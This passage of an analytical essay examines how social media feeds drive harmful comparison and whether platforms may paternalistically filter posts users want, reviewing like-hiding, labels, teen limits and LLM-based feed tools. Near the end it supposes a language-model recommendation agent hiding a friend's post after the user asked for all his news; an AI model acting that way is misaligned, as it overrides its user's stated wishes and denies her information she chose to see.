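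The choice of default matters more than this disagreement suggests. According to an internal document quoted in the complaint, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. If hiding counts reduced like comparison by 0.14 SD for everyone who had them hidden, the average reduction across all users would be about 0.05 SD with counts hidden by default and 0.001 SD with the opt-in setting Instagram chose. People who look for the setting may benefit more than average, but there are very few of them.

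In *Why Instagram’s Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, the artist Ben Grosser objects that Instagram hid likes but left every other number in place, so users could compare comment counts instead. His objection is a good reason not to judge the effect of removing all such numbers from this test.

Independent evidence is weaker. In *Hiding Instagram Likes*, Wallace and Buil (2020) asked American Instagram users to imagine posting a picture about climate change and getting many more or many fewer likes than they would need to be satisfied. Half read that their followers could see the number of likes, and the other half read that it was hidden from followers. Negative feelings averaged 2.99 out of 5 with visible likes and 2.69 with hidden ones, but hiding likes helped only people who imagined getting many likes. Loneliness did not differ between the visible and hidden groups.

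Oddly, people who imagined getting many likes felt worse than those who imagined getting few. Wallace and Buil suggest that popular users feel pressure to stay popular. But they dropped 156 of 436 participants for misremembering the scenario, including many who had read that their likes were hidden, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. The experiment also tested how people feel about their own likes, so it provides little evidence about how someone feels when looking at an influencer's likes.

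### Warnings and retouching labels

Some governments have tried to change how viewers interpret pictures by requiring labels on edited ones. Since 2017, France has required a label on commercial photos digitally edited to make a model's figure thinner or fuller. Norway's broader rule, in force since 2022, requires advertisers and paid influencers to label pictures in which they have altered a body's shape, size or skin. Neither rule covers a friend who slims her waist in a holiday photo, or an influencer who uses lighting and a pose to look slimmer.

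Labels and disclaimers are based on the idea that a picture hurts less if viewers know it doesn't show an ordinary body. *This is an Insta-vention!* (Weber, Messingschlager and Stein, 2021) reviews earlier tests, mostly of labels on fashion and magazine images. A few found a benefit, but a 2020 meta-analysis concluded that any benefits were limited. Two studies of disclaimers that influencers seemed to have written themselves, such as one admitting that a pose made their waist look smaller, also found little effect.

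Weber and colleagues thought an official warning might work better. In their first experiment, 391 people looked at one of two invented Instagram profiles. One suggested a healthy, active life of travel, exercise and study, and its posts had many likes. The other suggested the opposite. Neither showed any people, so the experiment was about lifestyle rather than looks. Half the participants saw a notice in large letters above the profile that many users show only their best side and that pictures are often heavily edited.

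Among people who saw the enviable profile, those with the warning rated themselves somewhat better relative to its owner than those without it (5.9 versus 5.4 on a ten-point scale). But they felt no less envy, and their mood and self-esteem were no better.

The experiment was limited in its ability to show a benefit from the warning. Envy was the only feeling that differed directly between the two profiles, so there was little damage to mood or self-esteem for a warning to prevent. About 95 people saw the enviable profile with the warning and 95 saw it without, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.4 SD. The average harm from seeing people who seem better off on social media is only about 0.24 SD, so the experiment could have missed the effect of a warning that removed all of that harm.

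The second experiment had 184 participants in three groups. One group read about the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Another read that people can improve their abilities with effort (a "growth mindset"), and a control group read facts about Instagram. Everyone then completed four sentences about what they had read and looked at an enviable profile.

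In the simplest analysis, the first group reported less envy than the average across the groups, but this difference disappeared when the researchers added other variables. The growth mindset text may have backfired slightly, since people who read it rated themselves lower in comparison with the profile's owner. Weber and colleagues suggest that these readers may have concluded they weren't trying hard enough. If so, telling people that they can change could be a poor way to turn envy into inspiration. However, with about 60 people per group, this experiment was even less able than the first to detect small effects.

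Labels could also draw attention to what they warn about. Weber and colleagues cite research in which disclaimers led people to look more closely at pictures, although the warning they tested did not increase envy.

### Writing about oneself first

A different approach strengthens people's view of themselves before they compare themselves with others. According to self-affirmation theory, people who have just thought about something they value in themselves are less defensive when something threatens their self-worth. Stanford TIP Center's *When Self-Affirmation Meets Upward Social Comparison* describes two preregistered experiments by Anthony Chen and Catalina Toma that apply this idea to Instagram.

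In the first study, 197 people did a cognitive task and then either looked at an Instagram profile or wrote a post. Those who looked at their own profile were less defensive than those who looked at a stranger's, and those who wrote about themselves were also less defensive. Only looking at one's own profile improved mood. Chen and Toma think writing for an audience made people nervous.

The second experiment tested whether this protects people from envy. Some participants spent five minutes creating a post or story about themselves. All 220 then looked at the profile of someone they knew and thought was doing better than they were. Those who had created a post or story felt less envy, apparently because they had come to see themselves more positively.

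This is the best experimental evidence that changing how people use a feed can reduce envy, and it involved real acquaintances instead of invented profiles. But the summary gives no effect sizes, and the experiment measured envy soon after the exercise, so the benefit may be brief. A platform that encouraged everyone to post about themselves before scrolling would also add more selective highlights to other people's feeds. Looking back at one's own profile would avoid this, but the second experiment didn't test whether doing so reduces envy.

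### Limits on what teenagers see

In 2023 YouTube announced that it would limit how often it recommends certain videos to teenagers one after another. These include videos that compare physical features and rank some above others, and videos that idealise particular fitness levels or body weights. Teenagers can still find and watch them. YouTube made the change because its expert advisers said that one such video may be harmless but many in a row may not be.

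Meta's own research offers some support for focusing on how much comparison-related content users see. According to the Massachusetts complaint, the company identified 52 topics associated with more negative appearance comparison, and about one in five posts that women and teenage girls saw concerned one of them. Meta's researchers estimated that a majority of teenage girls made such comparisons once these topics reached 11–13% of what they saw, and that about 70% of teenage girls saw more than that.

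If seeing these topics caused the comparison, a limit of about 10% would be a reasonable starting point. But a girl who worries about her appearance may also look for posts about it, and in that case cutting her exposure would help less than the figures suggest. The documents also describe topics that were associated with less negative comparison, which a platform could recommend instead. Commonwealth of Massachusetts alleges that Meta never changed its recommendations accordingly. A randomised trial of the two kinds of topic would show whether recommending the second kind reduces negative comparison.

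In September 2024, Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which restrict sensitive content by default. Children under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta reported that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds kept the default restrictions. This is another example of how few people change a default, though many of these teenagers needed permission to do so.

Four of the five accounts in Accountable Tech's test still received content about body image or disordered eating despite the restrictions. One test account followed only the ten most popular accounts on Instagram. Each of the others followed ten popular accounts about health, fitness or dieting, and ten about hobbies such as tennis.

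The young adults who ran these accounts for invented teenagers also rated each day how an hour on Instagram made them feel, from 1 (worse about myself) to 5 (better about myself). The averages ranged from 2.0 for an account that followed weight-loss influencers to 4.64 for one that followed health and supplement accounts. What an account follows may matter a lot even with the restrictions on, though the accounts were run by different people, who knew the purpose of the test.

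The test can't show whether the restrictions reduce harmful content, because every account had them. A better test would compare pairs of accounts that follow the same people and differ only in stated age. If the teenage accounts received half as many diet posts as the adult ones, the restrictions would be useful despite their failures.

### Muting, resets and feeds that users describe

Users can also try to change their own feeds by muting accounts and keywords or marking posts as "not interested", and Instagram and TikTok let them reset their recommendations. A reset clears the preferences the system has inferred, but if a user still lingers on the same kind of photo, the system will soon start recommending more of them again.

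Muting keywords is an imprecise way to filter a feed. For *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) interviewed a user of the social network Bluesky who had muted 30 keywords and still saw political posts. Other interviewees said that asking a platform to show less of something made no difference. An Instagram user who wants to avoid photos of stomach muscles has an even harder task, because many of these photos have no caption for a keyword to match.

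Bonsai lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules, which the user can edit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits, and posts that score 0 never appear. The user also sets how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the ranking.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried it for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Fifteen of the feeds had instructions to filter something out, such as "outrage-farming content". One participant was pleased to see researchers' work without their political posts. The woman at the gym might similarly want to see a friend's news without her gym selfies, but muting the friend would hide both.

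However, six of the 15 participants found that their first feed did not meet their expectations, and either stopped using it or built another. Some also struggled to describe what they wanted. This may be a particular problem for feeds meant to reduce comparison, because a user may not know which posts make her feel worse until she sees them, or may be embarrassed to describe them.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is designed to make it easier for people to shape their YouTube Shorts feeds by prompting them for their preferences as they watch. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest a preference to avoid them. It removes unwanted videos from the feed and inserts wanted ones. It also searches for, plays and likes suitable videos in a background tab so that YouTube's own algorithm recommends more of them.

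The researchers gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven others, who had to remember to update their preferences on a separate page. Each person used the system for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

| Measure | Simpler version | Compass |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made to existing preferences, per person | 0.14 | 11.5 |
| Share of videos matching what people wanted more of | 20% | 49% |
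| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 21% | 59% |

The differences are large, though the second is partly automatic because Compass inserts matching videos. The increase in viewing time is more interesting because people watched the videos they had said they wanted when those videos appeared. This suggests that at least some of what people want on reflection can hold their attention.

Preferences to avoid content matter more for reducing comparison, and the two groups did not clearly differ on those. The simpler version also filtered out unwanted videos, and the study had no group without a filter, so it can't show how well filtering worked.

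Neither study measured comparison, envy or body satisfaction. People felt more in control of their feeds with Compass, but the groups did not differ significantly in how they rated whether their time was well spent. A ten-day study of fifteen volunteers would also be too small to detect the modest effects that experiments on comparison usually find.

### What a filter would get wrong

A filter against harmful comparison has to predict which posts will hurt each user. It can't rely on topic alone, since Tom's promotion hurt Anna but probably delighted his mother. Even identifying a post's topic is difficult. Barua and colleagues asked participants to label 408 pairs of videos and preferences, then compared their answers with those of several automatic methods. The kind of method Compass uses scored between 0.68 and 0.73 on F1, which combines the share of a filter's matches that are correct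 with the share of the right videos it finds. A filter would score 0.73 if, for example, 27% of its matches were wrong and it missed 27% of the videos it should have matched.

Errors matter more when the posts to be hidden are rare, because there are so many other posts to hide by mistake:

share of hidden posts that were mistakes = wrongly hidden / (wrongly hidden + correctly hidden)

Suppose a filter catches 80% of the body-focused and "eating disorder adjacent" posts described in Meta's study of teenagers and wrongly hides 5% of all other posts. The first row of the table is based on how often each group in that study saw the posts the filter targets.

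| Out of 1,000 posts | Teens who often feel bad | Other teens |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the filter should hide | 105 | 33 |
| Correctly hidden | 84 | 26 |
| Wrongly hidden | 45 | 48 |
| Share of hidden posts that were mistakes | 35% | 65% |

The same filter hides mostly harmful posts from vulnerable teenagers but mostly harmless ones from other teenagers. Filtering more for vulnerable teenagers would therefore make sense, but a platform would first have to identify them, which the diary studies suggest would be difficult.

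Some filtering mistakes are much worse than others. Hiding a stranger's holiday photo does a user little harm, but hiding a friend's engagement announcement might damage the friendship. Posts that support recovery from an eating disorder may use the same words and similar pictures as posts that encourage one, so a filter could remove both. Accountable Tech notes that Instagram's rules on sensitive content limited teenagers' access to safe LGBTQ+ content for months.

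Predicting distress perfectly would not solve the problem either, because people often don't regret seeing a post that made them feel worse.

A platform can reduce the harm from its mistakes by spacing out doubtful posts instead of removing them, as YouTube does, or by asking the user about unclear cases, as Compass does. It also needs a way to find its mistakes, since a user can't complain about a friend's post that she never saw. It could show her a small random sample of the posts it would otherwise hide and ask whether she was glad to see them.

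## Whether a system may filter out comparisons that a user seeks

Suppose a platform could predict that Tom's post about his promotion would make Anna feel bad for three days. It could leave the post out of her feed, and she might never find out. But Anna follows Tom because he is her friend and she wants his news. Whether the platform may hide the post therefore depends on both how much the post would hurt her and who should decide what she sees.

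### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because of a belief that it will be good for them. Hiding Tom's post meets the consent condition, because a person who doesn't know about it has not agreed to it.

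It is less clear that hiding the post interferes with Anna's liberty or autonomy. Nobody forces her to do anything, and she can still visit Tom's profile. Dworkin counts withholding information as interference if the person has a right to it, but people may disagree about whether Anna has a right to see Tom's news in her feed. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that also covers interfering with someone's decision-making. Hiding the post would do that if reading it would have led Anna to apply for a better job.

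Because of the condition about motive in Dworkin's definition, it would not be paternalism for a platform to hide upsetting posts partly because unhappy users leave. Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, objects that a test based on motive is a bad guide for companies, since they could avoid the charge of paternalism by not caring about their users.

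Donohue thinks we should ask whose decision it is. A mother may insist that her son wear a coat when it is −9°C, but she shouldn't normally insist on a blue one over a red one, because the colour is his to choose. Donohue argues that how Facebook's feed is arranged is partly up to the company, partly up to its users and partly up to society. Meta may take its users' wellbeing into account, but it shouldn't decide alone what they see.

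Philosophers also disagree about when paternalism is justified. Soft paternalists would interfere only with choices that are not voluntary and informed. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he does and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows about the damage and still wants to cross.

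The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought a choice deserves protection if it is "voluntary enough", and that it must be more voluntary when the possible harm is more serious and irreversible. Pressure from others, factual mistakes and emotions that interfere with clear thinking all make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, so his view doesn't directly settle what a company may do with a feed.

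Libertarian paternalists try to improve people's choices without taking any options away. Thaler and Sunstein (2003) argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that this is possible and legitimate. Their later test is whether people end up better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) compares such help in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* to a satellite navigation device, which suggests a route but lets the driver choose the destination.

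The test is easy to apply when someone already has a goal. Sunstein describes Luke, who wants to take his heart medication but forgets, and is glad when his doctor texts him reminders, and Ted, a smoker who has tried to quit and succeeds after seeing graphic warnings on cigarette packets. The test works less well for Mary, who would be content with whichever health insurance plan she got by default. Anna may be like Mary if she would approve of her life whether or not she had seen Tom's post. Sunstein accepts that the test can rule out some options here but may leave more than one, so somebody has to judge people's welfare directly or find out what informed people choose.

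### The case for filtering, in four premises

An argument for hiding a post from a user who wants to see it needs four premises:

1. The post harms this user.
2. The harm outweighs what she gains from it.
3. The system can tell when this is so.
4. Hiding the post does not wrong her.

Experiments show that idealised pictures lower body satisfaction on average, but a filter acts on individuals, and a month of diary data doesn't reliably predict who will react badly the next month. A supporter of filtering could reply that a risk of harm is enough to justify it. Graff (2025) makes a similar point about risks to autonomy in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*. We can blame someone for exposing a worker to asbestos without proving that it caused the worker's cancer.

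This reply is a good reason for a platform to stop recommending diet videos to people who never asked for them. It is a weaker reason to filter out posts that a user has chosen, because people often accept a risk to get something they want.

A post that lowers someone's mood may still help her understand herself, and filtering it out would remove that help. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. Brown thinks recommendations can prompt useful questions about oneself, as long as people don't treat them as answers. Anna might similarly learn from her reaction to Tom's post that she cares about promotion more than she had admitted.

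A user may also lose something simply by being overridden. If making one's own decisions is part of a good life, a filter that improves Anna's mood could still leave her worse off. But a user who has seen hundreds of photos of strangers' stomach muscles probably learns very little about herself from another one, so the case for filtering is more plausible for repetitive content than for a friend's news.

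A simple calculation shows how large the harm would have to be. Let p be the share of hidden posts that users would have regretted seeing, h the average benefit of hiding one of those, and g the average loss from hiding one of the others. Filtering helps on balance if:

p × h > (1 − p) × g

Suppose a filter hid exactly the posts that Facebook users remember making them feel worse. Only 45% of those users wished they hadn't seen the post. For the filter to do more good than harm, the average benefit of hiding a post from them would have to be more than 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, times the average loss from hiding one from the other 55%. Some of the 55% may not have cared either way, which would make that average loss smaller. But this calculation leaves out any loss from being overridden, and a real filter would also hide many posts that hurt nobody.

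Viewing time can't show whether a user wants more of what she watches. Brown says he might stop at a video for 12 seconds because he enjoys it, finds it eye-catching but a waste of time, or hates it, or because his spouse is talking to him and he isn't watching.

The obvious solution is to ask users whether they want to see such comparisons. Brown concludes that a recommender designed to serve what users want on reflection could hardly avoid asking. But asking weakens the case for paternalistic filtering. If Anna says she doesn't want to see posts about promotions, hiding them is not paternalistic, because she has consented. If she says she does, the system would have to override her stated wish. Filtering for her own good without her consent therefore requires a reason not to ask her or not to accept her answer.

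**Whether hiding a post wrongs the user.** Feinberg held that a person's life belongs to them alone, so only they may decide what to do with it when others' interests are not directly involved. Kantians similarly object that overriding an adult's decision treats that adult as a means to their own good.

Arneson replies that no right can be absolute in this way. A right against theft covers even a spare shirt button, but losing the button matters very little. Arneson thinks it can be right to interfere with someone's choice if doing so would barely limit their control over their life and would prevent an enormous harm.

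Hiding a few strangers' photos is a small interference, and it could greatly benefit someone at risk of an eating disorder. The benefit for most users is probably small, since even leaving Facebook or Instagram altogether improved people's emotional state by only about 0.05 standard deviations on average. Arneson's argument therefore supports filtering for a few vulnerable people much more strongly than filtering for everyone.

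### If no feed is neutral

A platform has to put something at the top of the feed. Thaler and Sunstein argue that starting points and defaults inevitably influence people, so "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided". Similarly, a school cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and students tend to take what is there.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) points out that feeds already promote certain values as a by-product of maximising engagement, so a filter would not be disturbing a neutral feed. Donohue adds that users are not morally entitled to any particular arrangement as a baseline, so the old ranking needs justifying as much as a new one does.

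An ordinary feed can also undermine autonomy. Graff gives the example of Alice, who sees photo after photo of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. She then sees an advertisement for a concert by a band she only vaguely likes and buys two tickets. The algorithm had learned that users like her tend to click on concert advertisements after seeing party photos.

Graff argues that autonomous people respond to good reasons and make choices that fit their wider commitments. If Alice had decided to spend her free evenings learning French, a feed that repeatedly drew her into going out would make her less autonomous. A filter that she understood could help her keep to her plan. But a hidden filter could also make someone less autonomous. If Anna is deciding whether to stay in her job, hiding Tom's promotion from her would take away a reason she might have acted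 on.

However, even if a feed can't avoid influencing its users, it can avoid being paternalistic. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level to make students healthier is acting for their good, while one who arranges the food at random is not, even if the students end up eating the same things. Similarly, a chronological feed influences Anna, but nobody put Tom's post at the top because they thought it would be good for her. Ranking by engagement to sell advertisements isn't paternalistic either, though that hardly makes it more acceptable.

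The reply therefore removes the assumption that doing nothing is harmless, but it doesn't refute the charge of paternalism. We still have to ask why the platform chose one arrangement over another and whether it had the right to make that choice.

The argument that a system can't avoid choosing what to show applies more to recommendations than to requests. A librarian has to choose which books to put on display, but if a reader asks for a particular book, the librarian shouldn't pretend that it isn't there. If Anna searches for Tom's name, her request provides a natural baseline, and leaving out his latest post would be a refusal.

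### Four users

The woman at the gym follows fitness influencers because she hopes they will motivate her to train harder. A soft paternalist could make sure her choice is informed, for example by telling her once that photos like theirs tend to lower body satisfaction. After that, she should be free to keep following them.

Some paternalists would interfere when people choose means that are likely to defeat their own ends. In the experiment by Grubbs and Henniger, fitness influencers didn't motivate participants to exercise, so a woman who follows them for motivation may be wrong about what helps her. But the experiment measured an average effect, and she can check whether she trains more. Telling her about the experiment would respect her choice better than hiding the posts.

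She may also regret the habit in a year. Arneson explains that, on Feinberg's view, her later regret would not justify interfering now. If young adults choose to smoke knowing that older smokers usually regret it, a soft paternalist has to accept their choice.

Suppose someone recovering from an eating disorder searches for pictures of very thin bodies late at night. The possible harm is serious and may be hard to reverse, so Feinberg's standard for a voluntary choice would be high. The search may also be compulsive, and she may wish she didn't want to make it. Still, a history of illness doesn't show that every search is involuntary, and she might be looking for other people's accounts of recovery.

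*Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes a passage in which Feinberg allows temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary. A platform could similarly pause a user's search, offer her support and ask whether she wants to continue. It could also stop recommending the kind of pictures she searched for, which is easier to justify because she has no strong claim to recommendations she didn't ask for. Refusing to show the search results after she confirms that she wants them would require either good evidence that she isn't choosing freely or an appeal to hard paternalism.

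The best solution may be a filter that the user sets up when she is well and that she can't switch off immediately. Feinberg argues that people may bind their future selves, so holding her to her earlier decision for a day doesn't necessarily violate her autonomy.

Many people seem to want limits of this kind. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70% said they had at least some problem with self-control. Sugden, an economist who criticises Thaler and Sunstein's test, doubts that people commonly admit to such problems. Brown describes stronger evidence from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who gave people screen-time limits that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to use the limits, 78% set binding ones and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The participants limited their time, not the posts they saw, and the study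 didn't test people with eating disorders.

Mill thought that people must justify interfering with an adult, but that those who object to interfering with a child must make the case against it. This makes it much easier to defend a filter for a 14-year-old who wants to see diet videos, although the filter's benefits are uncertain because of the lack of trials in people under 16.

It doesn't follow that the platform should decide. Parents have a duty to care for their children, but a company's relationship with its users, as Donohue points out, is not one of care. A reasonable arrangement might be a default setting required by law or agreed with parents, with the teenager gaining more control as she gets older.

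Donohue's coat example also suggests a limit to filtering. Keeping diet videos away from a 14-year-old resembles making her wear a coat in winter, but deciding which classmates' party photos she may see is more like choosing the coat's colour for her. Party photos may hurt her too, but hiding them would interfere with her friendships.

Suppose Anna knows that her friend Tom's promotion will upset her but still wants to hear about it. She may want to congratulate him, or she may not want her friends to have to hide their successes from her. Her choice is voluntary and informed, so a soft paternalist has no grounds to interfere. Hiding Tom's post also fails Thaler and Sunstein's test, because she would judge herself worse off.

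A hard paternalist would have only a weak case that three bad days outweigh these reasons. It would mean giving Anna's mood more weight than she does, even though she will soon recover. Keeping the filter secret would weaken the case further, because Tom might wonder why she never congratulated him.

### Four ways to filter

How a platform filters posts can matter as much as which posts it hides. The table compares four methods.

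| Method | Consent | What the user knows | How she can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden demotion | None | Nothing | Only by suspecting it and looking for the posts |
| Disclosed default | Assumed if she leaves it on | That there is a filter, and why | Change a setting |
| Prompt | Asked for each time | What the platform suggests, and why | Decline |
| Requested filter | Given in advance | What she asked it to hide | Change or delete the request |

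*Hidden demotion* is the hardest to justify. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) explains that a platform can leave a post online but rank it so low that the feed no longer delivers it to anyone. Dworkin suggests that a hidden influence limits people's autonomy if, once they knew about it, they would reject it and it would stop working. By that standard, hiding Tom's post from Anna limits her autonomy, but hiding spam from her does not.

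Hidden filters can also mislead people about themselves and their friends. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of content for conservative Muslim women and concludes that she must behave like one. She distances herself from her relatives, although the platform could be recommending the content because she lives in a neighbourhood with many Muslims. Similarly, if a platform hid all of Anna's friends' promotions from her, she might conclude that nobody she knows is doing better than she is.

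Secrecy may not be necessary. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, telling people that someone had chosen a default because it usually works did not weaken its effect.

A disclosed default is better because users can see it and switch it off. But few people change defaults, so leaving one on is weak evidence that they agree with it. A default is easiest to defend when most informed users would choose it and a mistake would do little harm. Reducing recommendations of diet videos from strangers might meet both conditions, but hiding friends' good news probably would not.

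A *prompt* leaves the decision with the user. The platform might tell the woman at the gym that she often looks at photos of very fit people and ask whether she wants more, fewer or about the same. But if it keeps asking after she has answered, it is pressuring her.

A filter that the user requests isn't paternalistic, since the user has consented to it. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting people give a feed instructions in ordinary language, much like the Bonsai tool by El Malki and colleagues. Users could also adjust the strength of each instruction if the algorithm applied it too strongly or too weakly. The proposal is partly meant for people who habitually engage with content they don't want to see.

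The filter could also work for the user instead of the platform. In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues argue that current recommenders compromise users' agency, and propose that language model agents select content instead. A platform's commercial interests would then be less likely to shape what Anna saw. But her agent could still be paternalistic if it hid Tom's post after she had asked for all of his news.

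Requested filters have two drawbacks. Many users ignore the controls that platforms give them, although Brown notes that this finding comes from simple buttons such as "see fewer posts like this" and may not apply to a conversation with a language model. People also can't ask for things they don't yet know they want. House, for example, would probably never have requested a sapphic playlist. Brown suggests telling users which groups the system matches them with and asking whether they want more of what those groups like, which would give them control without removing every surprise.

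A platform might do best to limit strangers' diet videos by default, ask users about unclear cases and let them set stricter filters, while leaving friends' posts unfiltered unless a user asks otherwise.

### Posters who lose an audience

Filtering also affects the people whose posts it hides. Dworkin calls paternalism impure when it interferes with more people than it protects, as when a government bans cigarette manufacturing to protect smokers. A filter that hides influencers' photos to protect their followers is similar, except that the influencers may be doing nothing wrong. A woman who posts about her training could lose much of her audience, and perhaps her income, because of how other people react to her body.

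Nobody has a right to other people's attention, so an influencer can't complain if followers mute her or ask for fewer fitness posts. She has a better complaint if her followers want to see her posts and the platform secretly hides them. Tom would have the same complaint if the platform hid the post about his promotion. Suppose 20 of his 190 friends would feel worse after seeing it. If they resembled the people in the Facebook survey, about nine would wish they hadn't seen it. If the platform hid the post from all 20, Tom would lose about 11 readers who had no such wish, and he might take their silence as indifference.

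A platform could tell posters when it limits their reach, so they could object. But telling Tom that it hid his news from Anna to avoid upsetting her would reveal something about her that she might not want him to know. The platform could instead tell him only how many people the filter affected, provided the number was large enough that he couldn't guess who they were.
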